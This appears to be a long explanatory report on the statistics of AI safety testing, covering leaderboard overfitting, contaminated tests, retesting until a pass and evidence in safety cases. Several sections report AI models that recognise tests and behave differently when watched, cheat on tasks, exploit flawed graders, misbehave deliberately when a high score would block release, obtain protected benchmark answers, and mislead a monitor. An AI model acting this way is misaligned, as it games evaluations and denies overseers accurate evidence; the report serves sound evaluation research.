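Luck can also get a model past a threshold. If the developer will release only a model that scores 4 per cent or less, each of these versions has about an 8 per cent chance of passing. With 20 versions, the chance that at least one passes is about 80 per cent. This can happen without cheating if the team keeps trying versions until one passes. The team may not notice how many attempts it has made, because every checkpoint, system prompt or filter setting it dropped for a poor score counts as one.

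In practice the effect is often smaller. Versions of the same model tend to fail on the same prompts, so their scores differ less than independent results would. The versions usually also differ in quality. If their true failure rates vary as much as chance makes their scores vary, about half of the best scorer's apparent lead is real. Picking the best scorer is therefore sensible, but it is a mistake to report its score as the model's failure rate when the developer could measure that rate on prompts not used to choose the version.

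### When each version depends on earlier scores

This calculation assumes that the developer had all 20 versions before seeing any results. Usually the developer looks at one score, decides what to change, and tests again. Statisticians call this adaptive data analysis, and it can produce much larger errors.

*The reusable holdout* (Hardt, 2015) illustrates the simpler problem with a cartoon about jelly beans and acne. Anyone who tests enough colours of jelly bean will eventually find one with a statistically significant link to acne. Researchers who list the colours beforehand can allow for this. For k questions fixed in advance and n independent examples, the chance that any answer is wrong by more than ε is at most 2k·exp(−2ε²n). To keep that chance constant as k grows, ε needs to grow only very slowly, in proportion to √(log k / n).

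The formula no longer applies once the choice of question depends on earlier answers, because each answer contains a little information about the particular examples in the test. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how this information adds up in competitions like those run by the company Kaggle, where a public leaderboard ranks entrants' predictions. Suppose an entrant who knows nothing about the subject repeatedly submits random answers to the same yes-or-no questions, then combines the submissions that got more than half right by majority vote. Each of those submissions has a tiny advantage by luck, and the vote combines these into a larger one.

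The approximate results for a test of 1,000 questions would be as follows.

| Random submissions | Leaderboard score of the best one | Leaderboard score of the majority vote | Score of either on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 54% | 55% | 50% |
| 200 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 71% | 50% |

The error from the combined vote grows in proportion to √(k/n). A development team would not submit random answers, but it might try many small changes and put all those that raised the score into the next version. That version would then include some changes that helped only on the test.

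*The Generic Holdout* measures this loss by the number of questions a dataset can support. That number can grow exponentially with the size of the dataset if the analyst fixes the questions beforehand, but it grows only in proportion to the size if each question depends on earlier answers and the analyst takes no precautions.

### The reusable holdout and the Ladder

A test can last longer if each use reveals less about it. *The Reusable Holdout* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) proposed a method for analysts who have a training set they can examine freely and a hidden holdout set. The analyst can query the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which computes the answer to each question on both sets. If the two answers are close, it returns the training answer, so the analyst learns almost nothing new about the hidden examples. If they differ by more than a threshold,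 it returns the holdout answer with random noise added.

The noise comes from differential privacy, a technique for publishing statistics about a group while revealing very little about any one member, in this case a test example. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015) gives the guarantee, which holds however the analyst chooses the questions. With this method, the number of questions a dataset can support grows with the square of its size.

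Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for the narrower job of keeping an honest record of the best score so far. It compares each new version with the previous best and reports an improvement only if it exceeds a set step. If R_S(f_t) is the failure rate of version t on the test set S, η is the step and R_t is the figure the developer sees, the rule is:

- If R_S(f_t) < R_{t−1} − η, then R_t is R_S(f_t), rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
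- Otherwise, R_t = R_{t−1}.

For example, with a step of one percentage point and a best rate of 5 per cent, a version that fails 4.4 per cent of the time leaves the figure at 5, so the developer does not learn whether that version scored 4.4 or 9. A version that fails 3.1 per cent of the time changes the figure to 3. The rate can fall by a whole point only a few times before it reaches zero, so the developer receives very few new figures, however many versions it tries.

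Blum and Hardt prove that with k submissions and n hidden answers, the Ladder's error grows at most in proportion to (log k / n)^(1/3). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies this bound by about 1.4, while the same increase under the majority-vote attack multiplies the error of Kaggle's ordinary scoring by 10. They also show that no method can guarantee an error that grows more slowly than √(log k / n). When they ran the attack on 4,000 hidden answers, Kaggle's method soon gave badly inflated scores, while the Ladder's stayed close to the true scores.

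Blum and Hardt then recalculated the results of a Kaggle competition with 1,785 valid submissions. The Ladder produced almost the same ranking as Kaggle had, because there had been little overfitting to correct. They suggest that people who use a leaderboard only to check whether their latest entry clearly beats their previous best are in effect already following the Ladder's rule, which would explain why there was so little overfitting. A developer can do the same without the algorithm by ignoring small improvements.

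### Where safety testing departs from the theory

These methods assume that the test examples are independent random draws from one unchanging population, and that this is the population the developer wants to know about. But users' requests change from month to month, and attackers look for requests that make the system fail. Red-teamers write their prompts to be difficult, so the prompts are not a random sample.

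A more serious problem is that a team repairing a model needs to read the failures, but the Ladder protects a test by hiding nearly everything about the result. Once the team has trained on those cases, limiting the precision of the score does little to protect the test.

The guarantees are also too loose for rare failures. With 20 versions and 1,000 prompts, the Ladder's formula gives an error of about 14 percentage points before any constant factor, which is useless when the true rate is 5 per cent. This is a worst case, and the method does far better in practice, but a developer could not use the guarantee in a safety case. Sharing a test loosens the guarantee further. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when one participant holds several accounts, the number of examples the Ladder needs rises in proportion to the number of accounts. Several teams at one company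 that tune against the same test and share what they learn are in a similar position.

Finally, an entry in a Kaggle competition is a fixed list of answers, whereas a language model can answer differently because it is being tested.

### Test material in the training data

Test questions and answers tend to end up on the web, and from there in training data. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes this problem in BrowseComp, a test of how well a model finds obscure information online. Answers have leaked through academic papers, blog posts and discussions of software. Because the test involves searching the web, a model can also come across the answers while taking it, even if they weren't in its training data. In some cases, Opus 4.6 worked out which test it was taking and obtained the protected answers.

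A leaked test of a dangerous ability makes a model look more capable than it is, so the developer may take unnecessary precautions. A leaked test of behaviour can make the model look safer than it is, because the model has seen what a good answer looks like. The second mistake is worse, and it is also harder to prevent because researchers publish detailed accounts of their test scenarios so that others can check their work.

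Some test writers put a distinctive string of characters, called a canary string, in their files so that developers can find the files in training data and remove them. This works only if people who copy the questions also copy the string, and if developers look for it.

Even a perfect search for copied text would miss training cases that only resemble the test. The developer may have written those cases on purpose, as Anthropic did when it trained models on dilemmas like its blackmail test. That training improved the models' results on the test but not on a wider audit. The best sign of this problem is probably a large gap between scores on the old test and on one that measures the same behaviour in a different way.

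### A measured case: Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public website, people ask two unnamed models a question and vote for the better answer. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each model i a strength πᵢ and a πᵢ/(πᵢ + πⱼ) chance of beating model j. On the site's scale, a model with a 100-point lead wins about 64 per cent of the time. Since anyone can ask anything, the test should be harder to overfit than a fixed list of questions.

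*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined about 2 million of these contests, involving 243 models, and found that companies could test several unreleased versions under anonymous labels and publish the score of only one. Meta tested 27 versions in the run-up to Llama 4's release, and Google tested 10 between January and March 2025.

Many of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes its own models, so they could try the practice themselves. They entered two identical copies of a small Cohere model, which scored 1,069 and 1,052, with four models from other companies or laboratories ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them.

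Arena, which runs the site, objected that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but a company exploits noise when it publishes the best of several scores. Arena's objection to the estimated size of the effect is stronger. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain from private testing, but they give it as about 50 points for 20 versions in one place and about 100 points for 10 versions in another. Arena pointed out that the result depends on how much they assumed the versions would vary. Its own estimate was about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive.

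Both sides have an interest in the answer, since Cohere competes on the leaderboard and Arena's reputation depends on it. But they agree on the direction of the bias, and Arena's figure is a reasonable estimate of how much of it is due to luck alone. A company that enters versions that really differ will gain more, although some of that gain reflects a better model.

Singh and colleagues also measured the effect of training on material like the test. They trained three copies of a 7-billion-parameter model on the same amount of data, varying the share that came from Arena. They then compared the copies with a Llama model on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult questions from Arena's users, using another language model as the judge.

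| Share of training data from Arena | Wins against the Llama model on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU, a general knowledge test |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, while the score on general knowledge fell slightly. Arena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed test with no human voters, so the result is weak evidence about the live site. The model may also have improved at the questions Arena's users like to ask, which a multiple-choice test of general knowledge would not detect. The experiment still shows that a developer could double its score on one test without improving on the other.

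Some of the new questions on the live site also repeat earlier ones. Of the prompts that Singh and colleagues collected in December 2024, 7.3 per cent appeared again word for word in January, or about 9 per cent counting close paraphrases. Companies with many models on the site receive more of these prompts, so they have a better idea of what people will ask the next month.

Arena has since changed some of its rules. Under its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, a score that includes pre-release votes stays preliminary until enough new votes arrive. Companies can still test several versions privately. The new rule reduces the effect of luck on the winning version's score, because the new votes weren't used to choose that version, but it doesn't address training on similar questions.

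### Models that recognise a test

Unlike the other causes, evaluation awareness depends on the model rather than on what the developer does with a test. If a model behaves well only when it believes someone is testing it, a perfectly secret set of new questions will still give the wrong result.

Recent models very often suspect that they are being tested. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (AISI, 2026) reports that when AISI tested a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model acts as its developers intend. The underlying research, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

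With a suspicion rate of 96 per cent, it is almost impossible to study how the model behaves in such tests when it suspects nothing. But the rate does not measure how often the model suspects a test in ordinary work, or whether suspicion changes its behaviour. A model that always suspected a test would have no reason to behave worse in ordinary work.

Models can also recognise a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cites an AISI study of Claude Opus 4.6. The model correctly identified tests 80 per cent of the time, up from 72 per cent for its predecessor, but mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. A developer who counts only explicit statements such as "this looks like a test" could therefore miss most cases in which a model recognises one.

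Anthropic tries to examine more than the model's written reasoning. For Mythos 5.2, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of an automated audit, and a judge scored each one from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test was connected to a particular choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that Anthropic did not report whether awareness made the model behave better or worse in those transcripts, or by how much. Readers therefore cannot correct the safety results for it.

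### Where the awareness comes from

A model can start to recognise safety tests without being trained on them. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026), written with Apollo Research, examines a stretch of reinforcement learning meant to make OpenAI's o3 model more capable, before any safety training. During this stretch, the share of safety tests in which the model wrote that it might be in a safety test rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent. The share stayed at zero in tests of ability, so the model had not started to call everything a safety test.

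The researchers use "metagaming" for a broader habit of reasoning about how someone might grade or watch the work, whether or not the model thinks it is in a test. Reinforcement learning could plausibly produce this habit, because a model that correctly guesses what earns reward will tend to get more of it. The habit also grew in tests where the length of the model's reasoning hardly changed, so longer reasoning alone does not explain the growth.

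Later training had mixed effects. In a test where the model could falsify a log, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent by the time of release, and misbehaviour fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent. The researchers could not tell whether the model had learned better motives or had stopped writing down its guesses. In a test where a high score would stop the model's release, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 per cent, and deliberate misbehaviour rose from 1.7 to 10.8 per cent.

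The researchers also identify a risk in building tests from incidents. If a developer finds misbehaviour in real use, turns it into a test and trains until the result improves, the training may favour models that misbehave only where they are unlikely to be caught. Penalising behaviour that a detector flags can train a model to conceal the behaviour instead of stopping it.

### Recognising a test and acting on it

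To learn whether a model's awareness of being tested changes its behaviour, researchers have to vary that awareness and keep the rest of the task the same. Hobbhahn (2025) of Apollo Research reports experiments of this kind in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*. A model took more covert harmful actions when researchers removed signs of awareness from its reasoning, and fewer when they inserted them. In these models, at least, some of the good behaviour in tests depended on suspecting a test.

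A smaller experiment suggests that this can change quickly between models. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Claude models a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without an opening line describing it as part of a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The line reduced cheating from 34 to 7 per cent for Fable 5.2, but only from 57 to 53 per cent for its predecessor, Fable 5.1. The drop for Fable 5.2 is large, but peralice calls the results very tentative because the work took a couple of days and this comparison used a single task. Fable 5.2 still cheated on an ordinary programming task with a flawed marking scheme, and peralice thought it exploited such flaws about as often as Opus 5.5 did. Its low rate of cheating in an obvious trap was therefore a poor guide to its behaviour elsewhere.

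Results from OpenAI's newer models complicate this account. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar situations in real use. The tests used long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide what to do. All six models did worse in the tests than in real use, whereas most people worry that models will do better in tests.

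Hsu and Arnesen then varied what they told the models about the test. Telling a model only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it the purpose of the evaluation improved its results substantially, and giving it a false purpose made them substantially worse. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. For instance, a model that mistakes a safety test for a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would heed in real work.

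This may help to explain peralice's result. The added line announced a test and also mentioned that the benchmark measured behaviour, which is a strong hint about its purpose. The two experiments used different models and tasks, so this is only a possible explanation. But it suggests developers should record what a model thinks a test is for, as well as whether it suspects one. It also means they cannot apply a single correction for awareness, because the error can go in either direction.

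### Remedies and their costs

Keeping test questions private protects against leaks and makes it harder to train models on similar cases. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for harmful behaviour, keeps its benchmark questions private for this reason, according to its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. However, outsiders then cannot check whether the questions are any good. The questions also may not stay secret, because a tester who sends one to a model on the developer's own computers has to trust the developer not to keep it.

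Fresh cases are better still, but writing them takes work. Gray Swan gets new attacks from public competitions. It has held 19 since September 2024, with more than $1 million in prizes. In the competition that ended on 27 November 2026, attackers succeeded in 0.3 per cent of attempts against the most resistant model and 11.4 per cent against the least. It is fair to compare those two models because they were in the same competition, but much harder to compare either with a model from an earlier one, because the attackers will have improved in the meantime.

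A developer can also keep the people who train a model apart from those who audit it, much as Google DeepMind hides its assurance prompts from the development team. This slows repairs because the trainers cannot read the failures. The auditors could share some of the failures with the trainers and permanently stop using those cases as evidence. But even if the auditors report only a pass or fail, the trainers learn something about the test, and after 20 attempts a model may pass by luck alone.

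Models are less likely to recognise that they are being tested when the test is taken from real use, as Williams and colleagues found with replayed conversations. But such tests need an existing product and users' consent, and they contain few examples of a behaviour that has not yet appeared.

None of these measures deals fully with a model that hides its awareness of being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators need access to a model's internal workings to detect awareness that the model does not write down, and to see how the model behaves when that awareness is suppressed. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview. Companies are reluctant to give outsiders such access because it exposes their most valuable secrets. Changing a model's internal activity may also alter more than its suspicion of a test.

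OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) therefore treats fixed tests as one method among several, alongside monitoring during training and use, and audits by people or programs that try to provoke misbehaviour. These methods do not all fail for the same reason. Monitoring may catch misbehaviour by a model that recognises a fixed test, but may miss it if the model also notices the monitoring.

### Keeping and retiring tests

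When a test loses value as evidence of safety, a developer can still use it for a less demanding purpose. For example, the developer could keep three sets of cases and move cases between them only from the bottom of this table to the top.

| Set | Who sees the failures | What a good score supports | When to move or retire the cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regression tests | Everyone, including trainers | Old faults have not returned | When nobody uses the model that way any more |
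| Tests for choosing versions | Trainers see scores, auditors see failures | One version is better than another | After an agreed number of comparisons, or a leak |
| Sealed tests | Auditors only | The chosen version's failure rate | After one release decision |

The developer would also record how many versions it had run on each set, and publish that number with the score. A reader could then make a rough allowance for luck. Without the number, a reader could not tell whether a rate of 3.7 per cent came from one careful measurement or was the best of 20.

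The main drawback of retiring tests is that comparisons over time become unreliable. Singh and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated leaderboard of four models. Users first ask mostly one kind of question, then gradually switch to another. If all four models stay, the final ranking reflects both kinds. If the organisers remove one model halfway through, its old results stay in the calculation but it never receives the new questions, and the ranking of all four changes. On the real leaderboard, 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped receiving questions, although the organisers had listed only 47 as retired.

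A developer can reduce the problem by running the old and new tests on the same model before dropping the old test. The hypothetical medical developer did this with its first version, which failed 40 times on the old set and 38 times on the new one. But with so few failures, the ratio of the two counts has a typical error of about 23 per cent. After five such replacements, the error would accumulate to about 50 per cent, and the developer could no longer say with much confidence whether this year's model was safer than the one from several years ago.

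A developer could avoid some of this loss by keeping a small sealed test set for long-term comparison and using it perhaps once a year, on one released model, without letting anyone train on the results. The set would last much longer than one used every week. It would still become dated as people found new uses for the model, and later models might recognise it more easily than earlier ones had.

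## How much evidence repeated rounds add up to

A sealed test gives an unbiased score for one version of a model, but its size limits the failure rates it can rule out. Serious failures are often so rare that even a flawed model completes the test without one. A developer with a clean result needs to know how low a failure rate it supports, and whether clean results from earlier rounds strengthen the evidence.

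### The rule of three

Suppose a model fails in a share p of conversations, and the test conversations are independent random draws from those that users will have. The chance of getting through one conversation without a failure is 1 − p, so the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)ⁿ. At the usual 95 per cent confidence level, the tester rules out any failure rate so high that a clean result would have had less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate left is the one for which

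(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians use the rule of three: if a test of n conversations turns up no failures, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. A thousand clean conversations therefore support a failure rate below 0.3 per cent. Supporting a rate below 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean conversations, and even that rate would allow up to ten failures a month in a chatbot that handles a million conversations a month. If the test does turn up failures, the 3 is replaced by a larger number.

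| Failures seen in n trials | Upper bound on the failure rate | Trials needed to support a rate below 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 300,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 470,000 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 630,000 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 1,050,000 |
| 9 | 15.7/n | 1,570,000 |

The third version of the hypothetical medical chatbot failed 9 times in 1,000 fresh conversations and passed because the developer's limit was 1 per cent. By this calculation, the true rate could have been as high as 1.6 per cent. To show with 95 per cent confidence that the rate was below 1 per cent, the developer would have needed four or fewer failures.

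Adversarial prompts do not meet the conditions for this calculation. Red-teamers choose prompts they expect to cause trouble, so the failure rate on those prompts is not the rate for ordinary users. It isn't the rate for future attackers either, who will learn from each refusal and try things the red team never thought of. The prompts also tend to succeed or fail together. If 1,000 prompts consist of 100 ideas in ten wordings each, and all ten wordings of an idea always get the same result, the test contains only 100 independent trials. A test with no failures then supports a failure rate below 3 per cent instead of below 0.3 per cent.

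The bound also holds only if testers notice every failure. If a grader catches only half of them, the bound doubles to 6/n. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company at first missed the fourth incident because an AI agent overlooked some of the test runs that had internet access. The wider search that followed could find only cases that were among the 9.2 million records flagged by a first scan and that Claude then recognised.

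### Retesting until a pass

Even a sound test can mislead if the developer repeats it after each failed attempt. Suppose a model has to answer 100 prompts without a failure, and its true failure rate is 1 per cent per prompt. Its chance of passing is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. If the developer draws 100 new prompts after each failed attempt and tries up to five times, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.63⁵, or about 90 per cent.

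| True failure rate | Chance of passing one test | Chance of passing at least one of five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 61% | 99% |
| 1% | 37% | 90% |
| 2% | 13% | 51% |
| 3% | 5% | 22% |
| 5% | 0.6% | 3% |

The error here comes entirely from stopping at the first good result. Only one model is tested, unlike when someone picks the best scorer among 20 versions, and each round uses new prompts that nobody has trained on.

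A team can unintentionally retest a system until it passes by chance. After a failed test, the team might add a line to the system prompt and believe that the line fixed the fault. If the line did nothing, the next test only gives the same system another chance to pass by luck. An engineer who blames a failure on a network problem and reruns the test may be making the same mistake.

If the model has not changed, the developer should combine the results from every round. Five tests of 100 prompts then count as one test of 500. A model that fails on 1 per cent of prompts would fail about five times in those 500, and its chance of passing all of them is under 1 per cent.

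### Error budgets and tests that can stop at any time

When the model changes between tests, the developer cannot simply pool the results, but it can limit its total chance of passing a bad version. It decides in advance how large a chance it will accept across the whole series, for example 5 per cent, and divides that among the planned attempts. A single test at the 5 per cent level needs 299 prompts without a failure to support a failure rate below 1 per cent. With five planned attempts, each test must be run at the 1 per cent level, which takes 459 prompts without a failure, to keep the chance of passing any bad version to at most 5 per cent.

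Teams rarely know how many attempts they will need, so they can allot half the budget to the first attempt, a quarter to the second, an eighth to the third and so on, and the total will never exceed the budget. The first attempt then needs 368 clean prompts and each later one needs about 69 more than the last, so the tenth needs 988. Because each new attempt takes more prompts, the team has a reason to find the cause of a failure before trying again.

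Both plans fix the size of each test beforehand. During a staged release, though, a developer may want to check the results every day and stop as soon as they are convincing. Ordinary confidence limits do not allow for this, because each check is another chance to see a result that looks convincing only by luck. In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald developed tests that do allow for it, so that inspectors of military supplies would not have to test more items than necessary.

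One such test keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each clean conversation multiplies the score by 0.999/0.99, or about 1.009, and each failure multiplies it by 0.001/0.01, or 0.1. Each multiplier is the probability of that result from a model that fails 0.1 per cent of the time, divided by its probability from a model that fails 1 per cent of the time. The model passes if the score reaches 20.

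For a model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent, the average multiplier is

0.99 × (0.999/0.99) + 0.01 × 0.1 = 1,

so the score does not grow on average, and for a worse model it shrinks. A theorem that the mathematician Jean Ville proved in 1939 implies that such a score has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however long the test runs and however often anyone looks at it. A model that never fails passes after 332 conversations, only 33 more than in the fixed test, and each failure adds about 254 to the number it needs.

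The guarantee holds only if the developer chooses the multipliers in advance and keeps the score after a bad run. Resetting the score to 1 after every failure would be another way of retesting until the model passes. The score also applies to only one version of the model. If the developer switched versions halfway, a score of 20 would show only that at least one version had a low enough failure rate.

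### What a change to the model does to earlier evidence

Engineers who wrote software for aircraft and nuclear plants had to deal with this problem decades before chatbots. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, considered a program that has run without failure for a time t₀ since its last repair. For an observer with no other information about the program, the chance that it will run for a further time t without failing is

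t₀/(t₀ + t).

A program that has run without failure for some time has an even chance of running without failure for that long again. An observer who wants an even chance of a billion more hours without failure must first watch the program run that long without failing.

A repair can introduce a new fault, possibly a much worse one, so the program's history before the repair does not strengthen the case as it would if repairs only removed faults. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that engineers have to run the repaired program for a long time, without seeing a failure caused by the repair, to be confident that it is even as reliable as it was before. In some large systems, reliability eventually stops improving because the next fix is as likely to do harm as good.

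The gains also shrink well before that point, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one set of test data, the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In data from several other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

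*The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (Butler and Finelli, 1991), a NASA paper, calculates how long such testing would take for aircraft. If a system may have only a 1 in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission, engineers running 10,000 copies side by side would wait 114 years on average for the first failure. The paper also examines a real program whose failure rate had fallen from 98 per cent of inputs to less than 0.1 per cent over six versions. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove about 17 faults to reach one failure in a billion hours. Finding the last one would take 42 years, even with tests running 1,000 times faster than real use.

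AI developers have an advantage here because they can run a language model through 300,000 conversations in parallel, perhaps within a day, and have another model mark the results. They also usually aim for less demanding failure rates. But a programmer who repairs ordinary software knows which lines have changed and can often argue that the repair doesn't affect the rest. That argument is harder to make for a retrained model, because retraining alters parameters throughout the model, and training on something as narrow as insecure code can change how it behaves in unrelated conversations.

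Comparing the old and new versions directly is good for spotting regressions, but it does not reduce the number of tests needed to show that failures are rare. The new version's failure rate cannot exceed the old rate plus the share of conversations in which only the new version fails. If a developer runs both versions on the same n prompts and finds none on which only the new version fails, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/n on that share. Keeping the added risk below 1 in 100,000 would therefore take about 300,000 comparisons, as many as testing the new version from scratch.

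Justifying the reuse of earlier results therefore requires knowing what changed. If the developer has replaced only the filter that screens the model's answers, earlier results for the model without the filter still hold. Results are also more likely to carry over if the model failed by a wide margin. Evidence that a model cannot complete the first step of a cyberattack may still hold after a modest update, but evidence that it narrowly fails at the last step probably won't.

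Developers also point to their record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for how much evidence such a record provides. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After eight good models, the probability that the ninth will be good is 90 per cent, and a ninth success raises the probability for the tenth to only 91 per cent. The formula assumes that the new product is of the same kind as the old ones, and they knew of no convincing way to measure that similarity for software. They thought a long record could build trust if each change was small, the interactions between parts were simple, and every version stayed in use long enough to show how reliable it was. New frontier models seldom meet these conditions.

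### Multiplying safeguards

Another way to save work is to test two safeguards separately and multiply their failure rates. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to 1 in 1,000 harmful requests, and its filter misses 1 in 100 dangerous answers. Together they would let through a dangerous answer to 1 in 100,000 harmful requests, and a few thousand trials of each safeguard would be enough for a rough estimate. But this assumes the filter works as well on requests that get a dangerous answer from the model as on any others.

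Littlewood and Strigini explain why that is unlikely. Even programs written by separate teams tend to fail on the same inputs, because some inputs are harder for everyone. Butler and Finelli calculated how much this could matter for a system of three programs that run once a second and vote on each answer. Each program fails once in a million runs. If the failures are independent, the system has about a 1 in 100 million chance of failing in an hour. If they are not, the chance could be anything from zero to about 1 in 100.

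Anthropic found this kind of shared failure when it tested its monitor on the Mythos 5 attack. The model's written claims that everything was simulated also misled the monitor. A developer who wants to know how often both safeguards fail has to test them together, which again requires the 300,000 clean trials.

British guidance for nuclear plants, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, avoided the problem by relying less on software. Designers could never assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so a plant that needed a lower failure rate had to have separate protection as well.

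### Forecasting failures too rare to see

The rule of three counts a harmless answer the same whether the prompt would draw a dangerous answer once in 20 tries or never, because the tester saw only one answer. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) uses the difference between such prompts to forecast failures that a small test is unlikely to show.

For each prompt, they estimate the chance p that the model's answer will show the unwanted behaviour. They can sample the model's answer many times, or calculate directly how probable the model makes a particular harmful answer. They then convert each p into a score,

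ψ = −ln(−ln p),

which rises as p does. Among the riskiest prompts, the score rises roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts. The researchers fit the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extend it to the number of prompts expected in use.

The table gives an invented example. The first two rows are measurements and the rest are forecasts.

| Number of prompts | Chance that the riskiest prompt draws a harmful answer |
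|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 460 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 60 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 15 |

A developer that ran each of the 1,000 test prompts on this model once would almost certainly see no failures. The forecast would still show that real use could include prompts that produce failures fairly often.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk across 90,000, the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 per cent of the misuse cases. Over a wider range of test sizes, with two Claude models and their base models, 72 per cent of the forecasts for the riskiest prompt were within a factor of ten. The average error for these forecasts was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some must have been very wrong. Underestimates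 are worse than overestimates because they give developers false confidence. The method underestimated the risk 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the scores.

The forecasts depend heavily on which ten prompts score highest, and a small test may contain no example of the worst kind of prompt. Jones and colleagues also assume that real prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and that attackers do not adapt to the model's answers. The method therefore helps most with harm that becomes likely through volume of use, and much less with new kinds of attack. It might complement OpenAI's replayed conversations, which cannot measure failures rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. The developer has to measure the scores again after retraining the model.

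### Keeping a safety case current

Developers usually have to judge a model from a mixture of evidence, such as tests of several versions, forecasts and monitoring records. A safety case sets out how this evidence supports a conclusion. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the three parts of a safety case. A claim is a true-or-false statement, such as "the model cannot plan a cyberattack". Evidence is the test results and other facts that bear on the claim, and the argument is the reasoning that connects the evidence to the claim.

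In aviation or nuclear power, the safety case is largely settled once engineers have checked a fixed design against its requirements. Lee and colleagues, mostly at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, give several reasons why this does not work for AI. Developers discover many of a model's abilities only after training it. Testers may have no agreed right answer to mark a model against, in which case they can say only that it does no worse than the system or person it replaces. And a supplier may change its model without telling the hospital or bank that has built on it.

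Lee and colleagues propose that developers update the safety case with each round of design or testing. An independent body would check it, and a public registry would store the approved versions so auditors could trace changes. Lee and colleagues also provide reusable patterns for common situations, including model updates, and apply their approach to an AI system that helps a government evaluate tenders.

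For the medical chatbot, part of such a case might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | What voids the evidence | Reassessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 1% of health conversations contain harmful advice | A sealed test and a monthly sample of real conversations | Retraining, a new system prompt or a new group of users | A fresh sealed test and a fresh sample |
| A separate program blocks any dose above the recommended maximum | Tests of the program on every medicine in its list | A change to the program or the list | The same tests again |
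| Doctors mark harmful advice consistently | A second doctor's marks on a sample | A new definition of harm, or new doctors | Another round of double marking |
| Staff can restore the old version within an hour | A timed drill | New servers, or deletion of the old version | Another drill |

Retraining the model invalidates the evidence in the first row but not in the second, because the program that checks doses does not depend on the model. This is one reason to put the most important protections outside the model where possible.

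*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposal from November, turns this idea into formal rules. Each piece of evidence comes with a record of the exact system tested, an expiry date and a list of what it depends on. A change to the system voids only the evidence that depends on whatever changed. In one example, an agent issues refunds, and the claim is that a check on the company's server rejects any refund over the limit, whatever the model writes. A new model would void a measurement of how often the agent attempts an excessive refund, but not necessarily the test of the server's check.

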